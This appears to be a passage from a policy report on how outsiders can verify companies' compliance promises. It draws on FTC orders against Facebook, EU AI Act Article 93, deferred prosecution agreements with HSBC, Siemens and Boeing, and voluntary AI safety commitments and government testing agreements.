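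Despite the approval, the states can still challenge the merger in a lawsuit of their own. The California Attorney General expressed disappointment with the decision in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026). The argument over how much deference judges owe the government has continued in another case, where the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, has filed comments on the standard of review for the settlement with the ticketing company Live Nation.

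### Facebook's public order and confidential assessments

In the HPE case, outsiders doubted that they had seen all the terms. They could read the terms of Facebook's consent order with the FTC, which became final in 2012, but not most of the evidence about whether the company complied. The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing it to be shared. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme. An independent professional had to assess the programme every two years for 20 years and report to the FTC.

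Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. The order required an assessor to certify this in almost the same words. The FTC released the assessments only with heavy redactions, which hid much of the detail about the controls and how PwC had tested them, so readers had little means of judging how rigorous the assessments were.

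In March 2018 the *Guardian*, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data. A researcher had collected it through a personality quiz that took information from the people who installed it and from their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Most of the collection happened in 2014, before the period that PwC's clean assessment covered. But Facebook learned in December 2015, well within that period, that the researcher had passed the data on. It demanded that the data be deleted but did not tell the users.

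The FTC's redactions also hid a warning from PwC's first assessment, in 2013. The *New York Times* reported in November 2018 that PwC had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to user data followed its policies. That problem was separate from Cambridge Analytica, though both concerned how Facebook supervised outside companies that received its users' data. If privacy researchers had seen the warning in 2013, they could have asked about app developers too. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed anything, since the FTC had the warning and could have asked the same question.

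In July 2019 the FTC announced a new settlement, with a $5 billion penalty. It alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data and by failing to vet app developers properly. Because the government was seeking a penalty, this settlement did need a judge, who approved it in April 2020. Several of the changes addressed weaknesses in the old assessments:

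- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors.
- Facebook must report to the FTC and the assessor, within 30 days of discovering it, any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.
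- The chief executive must personally certify compliance, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.

The order appears to have given the regulator better evidence. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme, and it proposed further restrictions, which the company contested. But the order did not require anyone to publish the assessments, so it did little to improve the public's evidence. The public learned of these findings because the FTC chose to use them.

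If an AI developer were under a similar order, a certificate of "reasonable assurance" would be even less informative without the methods behind it, because there are no settled tests for AI safety.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a power specifically for making AI safety commitments binding. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when those models pose systemic risk, meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its legal obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes such a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk during this dialogue,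 the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

As in a consent decree, the company avoids a contested case and the authority gets enforceable promises. But no judge has to approve them, so the procedure is closer to an FTC order. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the closure was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. Proceedings can end in a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* requires the Commission to take any commitments into account when it decides on a fine.

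The Commission can also gather stronger evidence than the FTC had from Facebook's first assessor. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the implementing regulation, it can request access to source code, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training), and everything the provider's own employees can use. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. The experts must keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

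Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish the commitments, invite comments on them or announce that a dialogue has begun. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the mechanism closely resembles the one in EU competition law, where a company can offer commitments to end an investigation without a finding that it broke the law. In competition cases, however, the Commission must publish a summary of the case and the main content of the proposed commitments, give outsiders at least a month to comment, and publish its final decision.

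The Commission may still choose to publish its decisions under the AI Act. The implementing regulation allows it to ask companies which parts of a decision contain business secrets, which would make most sense if it planned to publish the rest. But the most informative parts of a safety commitment, such as the level of dangerous capability at which a company must stop a release, may be the ones the company most wants to remove.

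The Commission has held these powers only since August 2, 2026, and the implementing regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It is too early to know how specific such commitments will be or how much of them outsiders will see. Article 93 does not require the Commission to announce a decision, so it could use this power without the public knowing. Christoph thinks the mechanism could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses it early and transparently, but warns that providers would conclude from vague assurances that the office wants to avoid confrontation. He also describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. If its staff cannot follow up on a confidential commitment, nobody else may be able to notice that a provider has broken it.

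## Deferred prosecution agreements and monitors' reports

Deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), which settle criminal cases without a conviction, are usually as public as consent decrees. But US judges have even less control over their terms, and monitors' reports on whether companies comply usually stay confidential.

### From investigation to dismissal

According to *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, US prosecutors increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) after their case against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, in which thousands of innocent workers lost their jobs. A DPA lets prosecutors punish a company without the side effects of a conviction.

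Judge Srinivasan (2016), in *United States of America v. Fokker Services B.V.*, describes how one deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) came about. Fokker Services, a Dutch company that supports aircraft owners, told the US government in 2010 that it might have violated sanctions and export controls on Iran, Sudan and Burma. Over the next four years it helped officials investigate and found that it had made 1,147 illegal transactions that brought in about $21 million. The two sides negotiated a DPA with a statement of facts, in which Fokker accepted responsibility for its conduct. In June 2014 prosecutors filed the agreement in court with one charge of conspiracy.

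Over 18 months, Fokker had to cooperate, put a new compliance policy into practice and pay $21 million. If it did, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently. If it did not, they could take the company to trial and use the facts it had admitted against it.

Most DPAs last between one and three years. During that time the company either reports on its own compliance or pays for a monitor to examine it. Prosecutors alone decide whether the company has done enough.

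### Why US judges have little say

A judge becomes involved in a DPA mainly because the Speedy Trial Act requires a federal trial to start within 70 days of the charge. Without an exception, a company could sign a DPA, wait for the deadline to pass and then break its promises with little risk of being tried. The Act therefore pauses the 70-day count while a DPA is in force, but only "with the approval of the court".

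The trial judge in the Fokker case was the first federal judge to refuse to approve a deferred prosecution agreement. He thought it too lenient because prosecutors had charged no individuals, required no monitor and set the fine no higher than the revenue from the illegal transactions.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision. Srinivasan wrote that the Constitution leaves decisions to bring or drop charges to the executive branch. A judge can check that a DPA gives the company a chance to demonstrate good conduct and is not a way to avoid the trial deadline. A judge may also be able to reject illegal or unethical terms, but cannot reject a DPA for being too lenient. The court contrasted DPAs with consent decrees, which a judge can enforce through contempt proceedings. A company that breaks a DPA faces no penalty from the court unless prosecutors pursue the charges.

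US prosecutors never have to convince anyone in open court that the conditions in a deferred prosecution agreement are strong enough. They also don't have to publish the alternatives they considered, although the government must do so when it settles an antitrust case.

The law in England and Wales is stricter. Under Schedule 17 to the Crime and Courts Act 2013, prosecutors must satisfy a judge that a DPA is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. They first go to the judge in private during negotiations, and return once they have agreed the terms. A judge who approves the DPA must give reasons in open court. Prosecutors must then publish the agreement and the judge's reasons, unless a law or court order prevents it.

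The judge also decides whether the company has broken the agreement. If prosecutors believe it has but choose not to go to court, they generally have to publish an explanation, which makes it harder for them to forgive a breach quietly. The Act allows DPAs only for listed economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, so a purely safety-related offence would not qualify.

### Agreements that no court receives

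In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the company meets similar conditions. Because they file no charge, they do not need a judge to suspend the speedy-trial deadline. The two sides keep the agreement and do not file it with a court.

Outsiders may therefore have no court record showing that a non-prosecution agreement exists. The Justice Department often publishes these agreements anyway, but its policy against confidential settlements would not require this because it covers civil cases.

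This also makes unpublished agreements hard to count. The law schools of Duke University and the University of Virginia maintain the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database of federal cases against companies. Researchers can list an agreement as missing only if they have heard of it, perhaps from a press release or a company's report to investors, so any count is a minimum.

### HSBC's monitor

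The best-known dispute over a monitor's report concerns the bank HSBC. In December 2012 prosecutors charged it with violating sanctions and with failures that had allowed criminals to launder $881 million in drug money. HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and accepted a five-year DPA. A monitor would assess its controls and report to the bank and the government, but not to the public.

Judge John Gleeson approved HSBC's DPA in 2013 on condition that he could follow its progress, and prosecutors began sending him quarterly letters. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) describes the April 2015 letter. The monitor believed that HSBC was acting in good faith but had moved too slowly in some areas and still had substantial work to do. Senior managers in one part of the business had failed to cooperate properly with internal compliance reviews. After reading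 the letter, Gleeson ordered the government to give him the monitor's full report.

The government asked Judge Gleeson to keep the monitor's report on HSBC sealed. It argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the weaknesses in HSBC's controls. Gleeson agreed at first. Then Hubert Dean Moore, a member of the public who had complained about HSBC to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wrote that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to unseal the report. In January 2016 he decided that redactions could address the government's concerns, and ordered the report's release with five of the six appendices still sealed.

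The appeals court reversed Gleeson in July 2017. The public has a presumptive right to see "judicial documents", meaning documents relevant to a court's work. The appeals court held that a judge has no authority to supervise a DPA without signs of misconduct, and that the bank's slow progress was not misconduct of that kind. The report was therefore not relevant to anything Gleeson had to decide, so it was not a judicial document. The court did not base its decision on any danger from publication.

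Under another type of settlement, the public might have had a right to see the same report. The Second Circuit discussed two of its earlier cases, one on corruption in a union and the other on conditions in two county jails, in which outside experts had reported on compliance with a civil settlement. The court had treated those reports as judicial documents because a judge had a role in overseeing the settlement. Public access depended more on the legal form of the agreement than on how sensitive the report was. A government that wants to keep compliance reports confidential therefore has a reason to choose a DPA over a consent decree.

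### The Siemens reports and the candour argument

The appeals court noted that Moore could still request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but it did not decide whether an exemption would apply. Journalists were already using FOIA to seek the monitor's reports on Siemens, the German engineering company that pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating the accounting rules in US anti-bribery law. The monitor, former German finance minister Theo Waigel, worked under a plea agreement rather than a DPA but did much the same job as HSBC's monitor. Over four years he made more than 150 recommendations and certified each year that Siemens was complying.

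100Reporters, a nonprofit news organisation, requested Waigel's reports and related records in 2013 and sued the following year. By the end of 2015 the Justice Department had released about 500 pages, many with redactions, and was withholding another 4,293 in full.

Waigel joined the case to defend the secrecy of his work. Courthouse News reports that he had promised Siemens confidentiality and argued that disclosure might deprive future monitors of unfettered access to companies. The Justice Department similarly argued that disclosure would make it harder to collect reliable information. According to this candour argument, people speak less freely to a monitor if they expect their words to become public, so the monitor writes a less informative report and the regulator learns less.

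The argument has some force, but a company under a criminal settlement has a strong reason to cooperate anyway, because prosecutors may revive the case if it doesn't. That threat is better at getting a company to hand over documents a monitor knows to request than at revealing problems that only an employee could point out.

Judge Contreras (2018), in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, tested the claims of secrecy by privately reading one of Waigel's annual plans and the matching report. He found that the plan mostly described the monitor's work in general terms, although the government and Siemens had described the plans as full of details about the company's business. It stated, for example, that the monitor had reviewed about 10,000 documents and observed more than 20 compliance meetings. In the section on the topics the monitor would examine, only one paragraph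 contained business information, such as how much Siemens bought from suppliers.

Contreras rejected the candour argument for much of this material because the FOIA exemption that the government had relied on protects only commercial or financial information, whatever the effect of disclosure on future monitors. He allowed the government to withhold some material about its internal deliberations and some personal details under other exemptions, but concluded that it had redacted too much under those as well.

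The ruling surprised companies. The law firm Weil, in *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information* (2018), told clients that they had until then been able to presume that information they gave a monitor would stay confidential. The case took four years, according to DWT (2018), the firm that represented 100Reporters. The journalists had requested the reports after Waigel finished, so the ruling came much too late for anyone to use them to influence what Siemens did.

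The two cases do not settle whether publication makes people less candid. The appeals court in the HSBC case did not need to decide that, and Contreras answered a question about the wording of a statute. But his review is good evidence that a judge should not rely on the parties' description of a document they want to keep secret.

Even without the reports, outsiders can look for conflicts of interest if they know whom a company nominated as monitor and how the selection was made. In another FOIA case, Contreras ordered the Justice Department to release the nominees' names and records about the selection process, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

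### Boeing

Boeing's DPA is especially relevant to AI because it arose from a company misleading a safety regulator about software. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, a flight control system that could push the plane's nose down. Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots needed.

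The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Boeing to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved because pilots did not need training in a full flight simulator.

Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was public and stated that it contained all the terms. It also explained why prosecutors did not appoint a monitor. They had concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the expanded role of MCAS, and the company was already improving its compliance programme.

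Boeing had to report on itself instead, submitting at least three written reports over three years and meeting prosecutors at least every quarter. The reports were to remain confidential, partly because publication "could discourage cooperation". Prosecutors could release the reports if they decided that disclosure would help them do their job.

The Justice Department had negotiated the DPA without consulting the victims' families. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department had told one of their representatives in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. In February 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors, but that he had no authority to change the agreement. Compliance Week reports that the families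 had wanted him to add an independent monitor.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the plane had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and that Boeing had no record of its employees' removal of the panel.

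Prosecutors had six months after the agreement's term ended to look for breaches. On May 14 they notified the court that Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. They set out the facts behind this finding ten weeks later, in an attachment to a proposed plea agreement, according to a July filing by the Department of Justice (2024).

Boeing had agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but O'Connor rejected the agreement in December 2024. He objected that it gave the court too small a role in overseeing the monitor and required the department to consider diversity when choosing one.

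The department changed course in May 2025, when it signed an NPA with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The deal required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor granted the dismissal that November. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the judge considered the NPA contrary to the public interest but found no legal basis for blocking it.

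The families lost their appeal on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the DPA no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. The court also found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the NPA, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It refused to rehear the case in May, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

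### What Boeing's reports could have shown

If Boeing's compliance reports had been public, outsiders might have noticed one of the problems that prosecutors later identified. Boeing employees stamp manufacturing and quality records, and the company relies on these records when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy. JD Supra, a legal commentary website, reproduces findings that Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. Boeing's compliance staff recognised that this created a risk of fraud and responded with training and reminders, but the company did not test enough to find out whether these measures worked.

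The DPA required Boeing's reports to include the results of testing its compliance programme. An airline, a union or a safety engineer who read about the training could have asked for evidence that it had changed what people did in the factory. But Boeing wrote the reports itself and might not have mentioned stamping. An independent monitor could have inspected the records directly.

The reports almost certainly would not have revealed the missing bolts, because they covered the company's general compliance with fraud laws, not the condition of individual planes. The last one was due about four weeks before the blowout.

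The agreement's focus on fraud was probably a bigger problem than the secrecy of the reports. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator, so they required it to prevent deception but not to build planes well. Boeing could have published every report and met every condition and still made serious manufacturing errors.

The prosecutors' own access was not enough either. They were entitled to the reports and to quarterly meetings, but did not announce a breach until after the blowout. They may have planned to decide whether there had been a breach only after the term ended. Even so, people who understood aircraft production might have spotted warning signs that fraud prosecutors would miss.

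Shareholders have also sued over Boeing's safety failures, and such suits can make internal documents public. But a Delaware court dismissed a case against Boeing's directors and officers over the problems that led to the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety could not proceed as a class.

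### How a DPA could work for an AI developer

Neither Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department nor OpenAI's memorandum with California is a DPA. Prosecutors would need evidence of a crime before they could make a DPA with an AI developer. Unless a law made it a crime to release an unsafe model, they would probably have to charge the developer with something like hiding test results from officials. The conditions might then have the same flaw as Boeing's, requiring the company to be honest about its models without requiring the models to be safe.

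The statement of facts would still be useful, because outsiders now often depend on developers' own accounts of what went wrong in an AI incident. A statement of facts is also negotiated and may leave out anything that prosecutors do not need for the charge, but it draws on a criminal investigation, and the company cannot simply disown it later. If anyone speaking for Boeing contradicted its statement, the company had to correct the record publicly within five business days of prosecutors' notice or be in breach. Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer also had to certify at the end of the term that the company had reported all evidence of fraud against regulators and airlines. An agreement with an AI developer could require executives to certify that they had reported all serious safety incidents.

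The case for keeping parts of a monitor's report secret would be stronger for AI than it was for HSBC. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers anywhere, possibly within hours. General findings are less dangerous to publish. Prosecutors disclosed that HSBC was moving too slowly and that some managers had not cooperated, without describing how to launder money through the bank. An AI developer's DPA could require the monitor to publish conclusions at that level of detail from the start.

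Like the law in England and Wales, the agreement could also require prosecutors to publish their reasons if they decide to overlook a breach.

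## Voluntary AI commitments and government testing agreements

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces nothing worse than criticism, whereas breaking a deferred prosecution agreement can lead to trial. Voluntary commitments therefore depend heavily on outsiders noticing when a company breaks them. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made several such commitments in public. They have also agreed to let governments test their models, but outsiders mostly cannot read those agreements.

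A public pledge and an unpublished agreement can cover the same activity. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that each of 16 signatories had given a government non-public information. It found such evidence only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. These memoranda were the best evidence that the two companies had kept the pledge, but the government had announced them without publishing their text.

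### What the pledges say

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted the White House's eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intend to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

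In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Both sets mix promises that outsiders can check with others that they cannot:

| Promise | Made to or at | What outsiders can check | What they cannot settle |
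|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant new model in scope | White House | Whether a report exists | When it was due, and which dangerous results the company left out |
| Offer rewards for reporting weaknesses, or add AI to an existing scheme | White House | Whether there is a scheme | Whether the company fixes what people report |
| Limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who need it | White House | Only what the company announces | Who actually has access |
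| Empower "trust and safety teams" | White House | Whether a team exists | How much power is enough |
| Publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France | Seoul | Whether the company met the deadline | Whether it follows the framework |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below set thresholds | Seoul | Whether the company has published thresholds | How it measured the risk, especially for a model it has not released |
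| Explain how governments and others take part in assessing risks, if they do | Seoul | Whether there is an explanation | Whether the explanation is complete |

The White House pledges also leave much of their scope to the companies. They apply only to a model that is more powerful overall than the best one the same company has already produced. A developer can therefore release a model weaker than its best without a report, even if that model is more capable than most competitors' products. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI gave a similar reason that year for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model".

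In the Seoul text, companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal more sensitive business information than the benefit to society justifies. They are still expected to share the details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate".

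Some exception is sensible, since a full account of how a company tests whether its models can help someone with biological weapons could be dangerous. But each company decides when the exception applies, and the text does not require it to say that it has withheld something. An outsider who finds no evidence about a safeguard therefore cannot tell whether the company is withholding evidence or has none.

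The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest to check because it had a deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies. One of them, Nvidia, was not among the original 16 signatories, so at least five signatories are missing from the list. But the frameworks are of limited use for checking conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published documents, concludes that they may work better as internal tools than as a basis for outside accountability. Discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and companies leave some details for later, which makes it hard to assess their plans before a danger appears.

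The latest pledge is also hard for outsiders to verify. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord, which Trump posted on social media and called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, but not whether its controls are robust unless somebody publishes the findings, which the accord directs to the company's own board. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that more than a month later the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

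### Scoring the White House pledges

The White House text does not define what a company must do to satisfy each commitment, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

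The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider threat programme.

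The study measures public disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a developer with excellent security could reasonably keep many of the details confidential. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

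High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the study notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

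Asking the companies directly does not necessarily produce better evidence. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wrote to signatories to ask what they had done about each commitment. Amazon described how it encrypts customers' data but did not mention its own model weights (Schrantz, 2025). Google answered the question about weights by saying that it trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. Neither company said in its reply how many employees could copy a model.

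Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet each part and whether they changed anything because of the commitment. This would help separate new safety work from what a company was already doing, which current scores cannot do. The report would still be the company's own account, although California and the EU have since made some safety disclosures compulsory.

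### The access promised to the UK

Researchers could compare companies' conduct with the text of the White House commitments, but they had no text for the promise of early access that AI companies made to the British government.

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023 and, according to a January 2025 TIME article, got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. In June, he announced at a technology conference that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give UK researchers early access (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he announced that companies and governments would "work together" on testing new models before release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute,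 to do this work.

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

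Clark's answer suggests that the companies had agreed to something but does not reveal what. No agreed text was public, so outsiders did not know which models the promise covered, how long before release the institute should receive them, or whether access meant more than an ordinary user would get. Public accounts also differed on which companies had agreed. Sunak had named three in June 2023, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four had agreed at Bletchley. Critics could reasonably argue that the companies had broken the spirit of the deal, but could not establish a breach of its terms.

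The government could have cleared this up by publishing what the companies had accepted. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about the access problem in May 2024, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves". They do not settle the matter, because companies are asked to consider evaluations by their home governments and other bodies "as appropriate", and the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is the US government.

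In practice, the institute later got early access to many models. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three out of ten attempts. But on September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and did not publicly explain the difference. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing advanced AI.

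The UK government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking an agreement. A spokesperson stressed that the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The lack of an accusation may mean that Anthropic had no obligation to provide the model, or that officials avoided a public dispute because the institute depends on voluntary access and they did not want to endanger access to the next model.

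### Google's late safety report

Critics had more evidence when they accused Google of breaking its public commitments. On March 25, 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said outperformed rival models on standard tests. The release did not include a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety testing. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) argued that this broke Google's promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

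Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On April 28, it published a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. It had earlier explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", although it had already made the model available to all its free users. The longer document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They objected to the late report and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that it had shared the model with several private testers, including Apollo Research, and that the institute had received it only after the public release.

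The complaint about the late report is weaker than it looks because the White House text sets no deadline, though publishing a safety report weeks after millions of people have started using a model defeats much of the report's purpose. The complaint about testing is stronger. Google had agreed in Seoul to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, but for five months it did not say whether the UK institute had been involved. This promise also had no deadline, so Google could argue that it eventually kept it.

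Because the text was public, though, the parliamentarians could quote it and ask Google to explain a specific omission. Google's answer publicly revealed a fact about government testing that neither the company nor the institute had volunteered.

By then some developers were putting less emphasis on pledges. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as concentrating on closer relationships with government testing bodies, and presents this as an attempt to avoid strict rules. If this is right, developers were moving from public commitments towards agreements that were mostly not public.

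### The US testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, describes separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each establishes a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

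The second Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated the agreements. On May 5, 2026 CAISI added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about how the work is done than the earlier announcement did:

- Developers frequently supply versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it.
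- Evaluators from across the government can take part, and a group of national security specialists from different agencies gives regular feedback.
- The agreements allow testing in classified environments.
- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased.

Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, and press coverage has not supplied it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* relies on the May announcement and a spokesperson, who confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs".

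A reader of the announcements therefore cannot tell how long before release CAISI must receive a model, which models are covered, whether a company can refuse, or what CAISI may publish without the developer's consent. The 2026 announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company can release a model even if the testers find a serious problem, but only the contracts could confirm this.

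It is just as hard to tell what the renegotiation changed. According to NIST, the revised agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement emphasised safety research, while the 2026 one emphasises national security and international competition and does not mention the British institute. The agreements themselves may have changed in the same way, or officials may have described similar terms differently for a new administration. Anyone can compare two versions of a White House pledge, as Wang and colleagues did when they noted that the scope of the commitments had shifted between July and September 2023.

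### The pause in publication

The public could still learn something about the testing because CAISI had published some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented that month's executive order on voluntary pre-release review. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a *Wall Street Journal* article that cited unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

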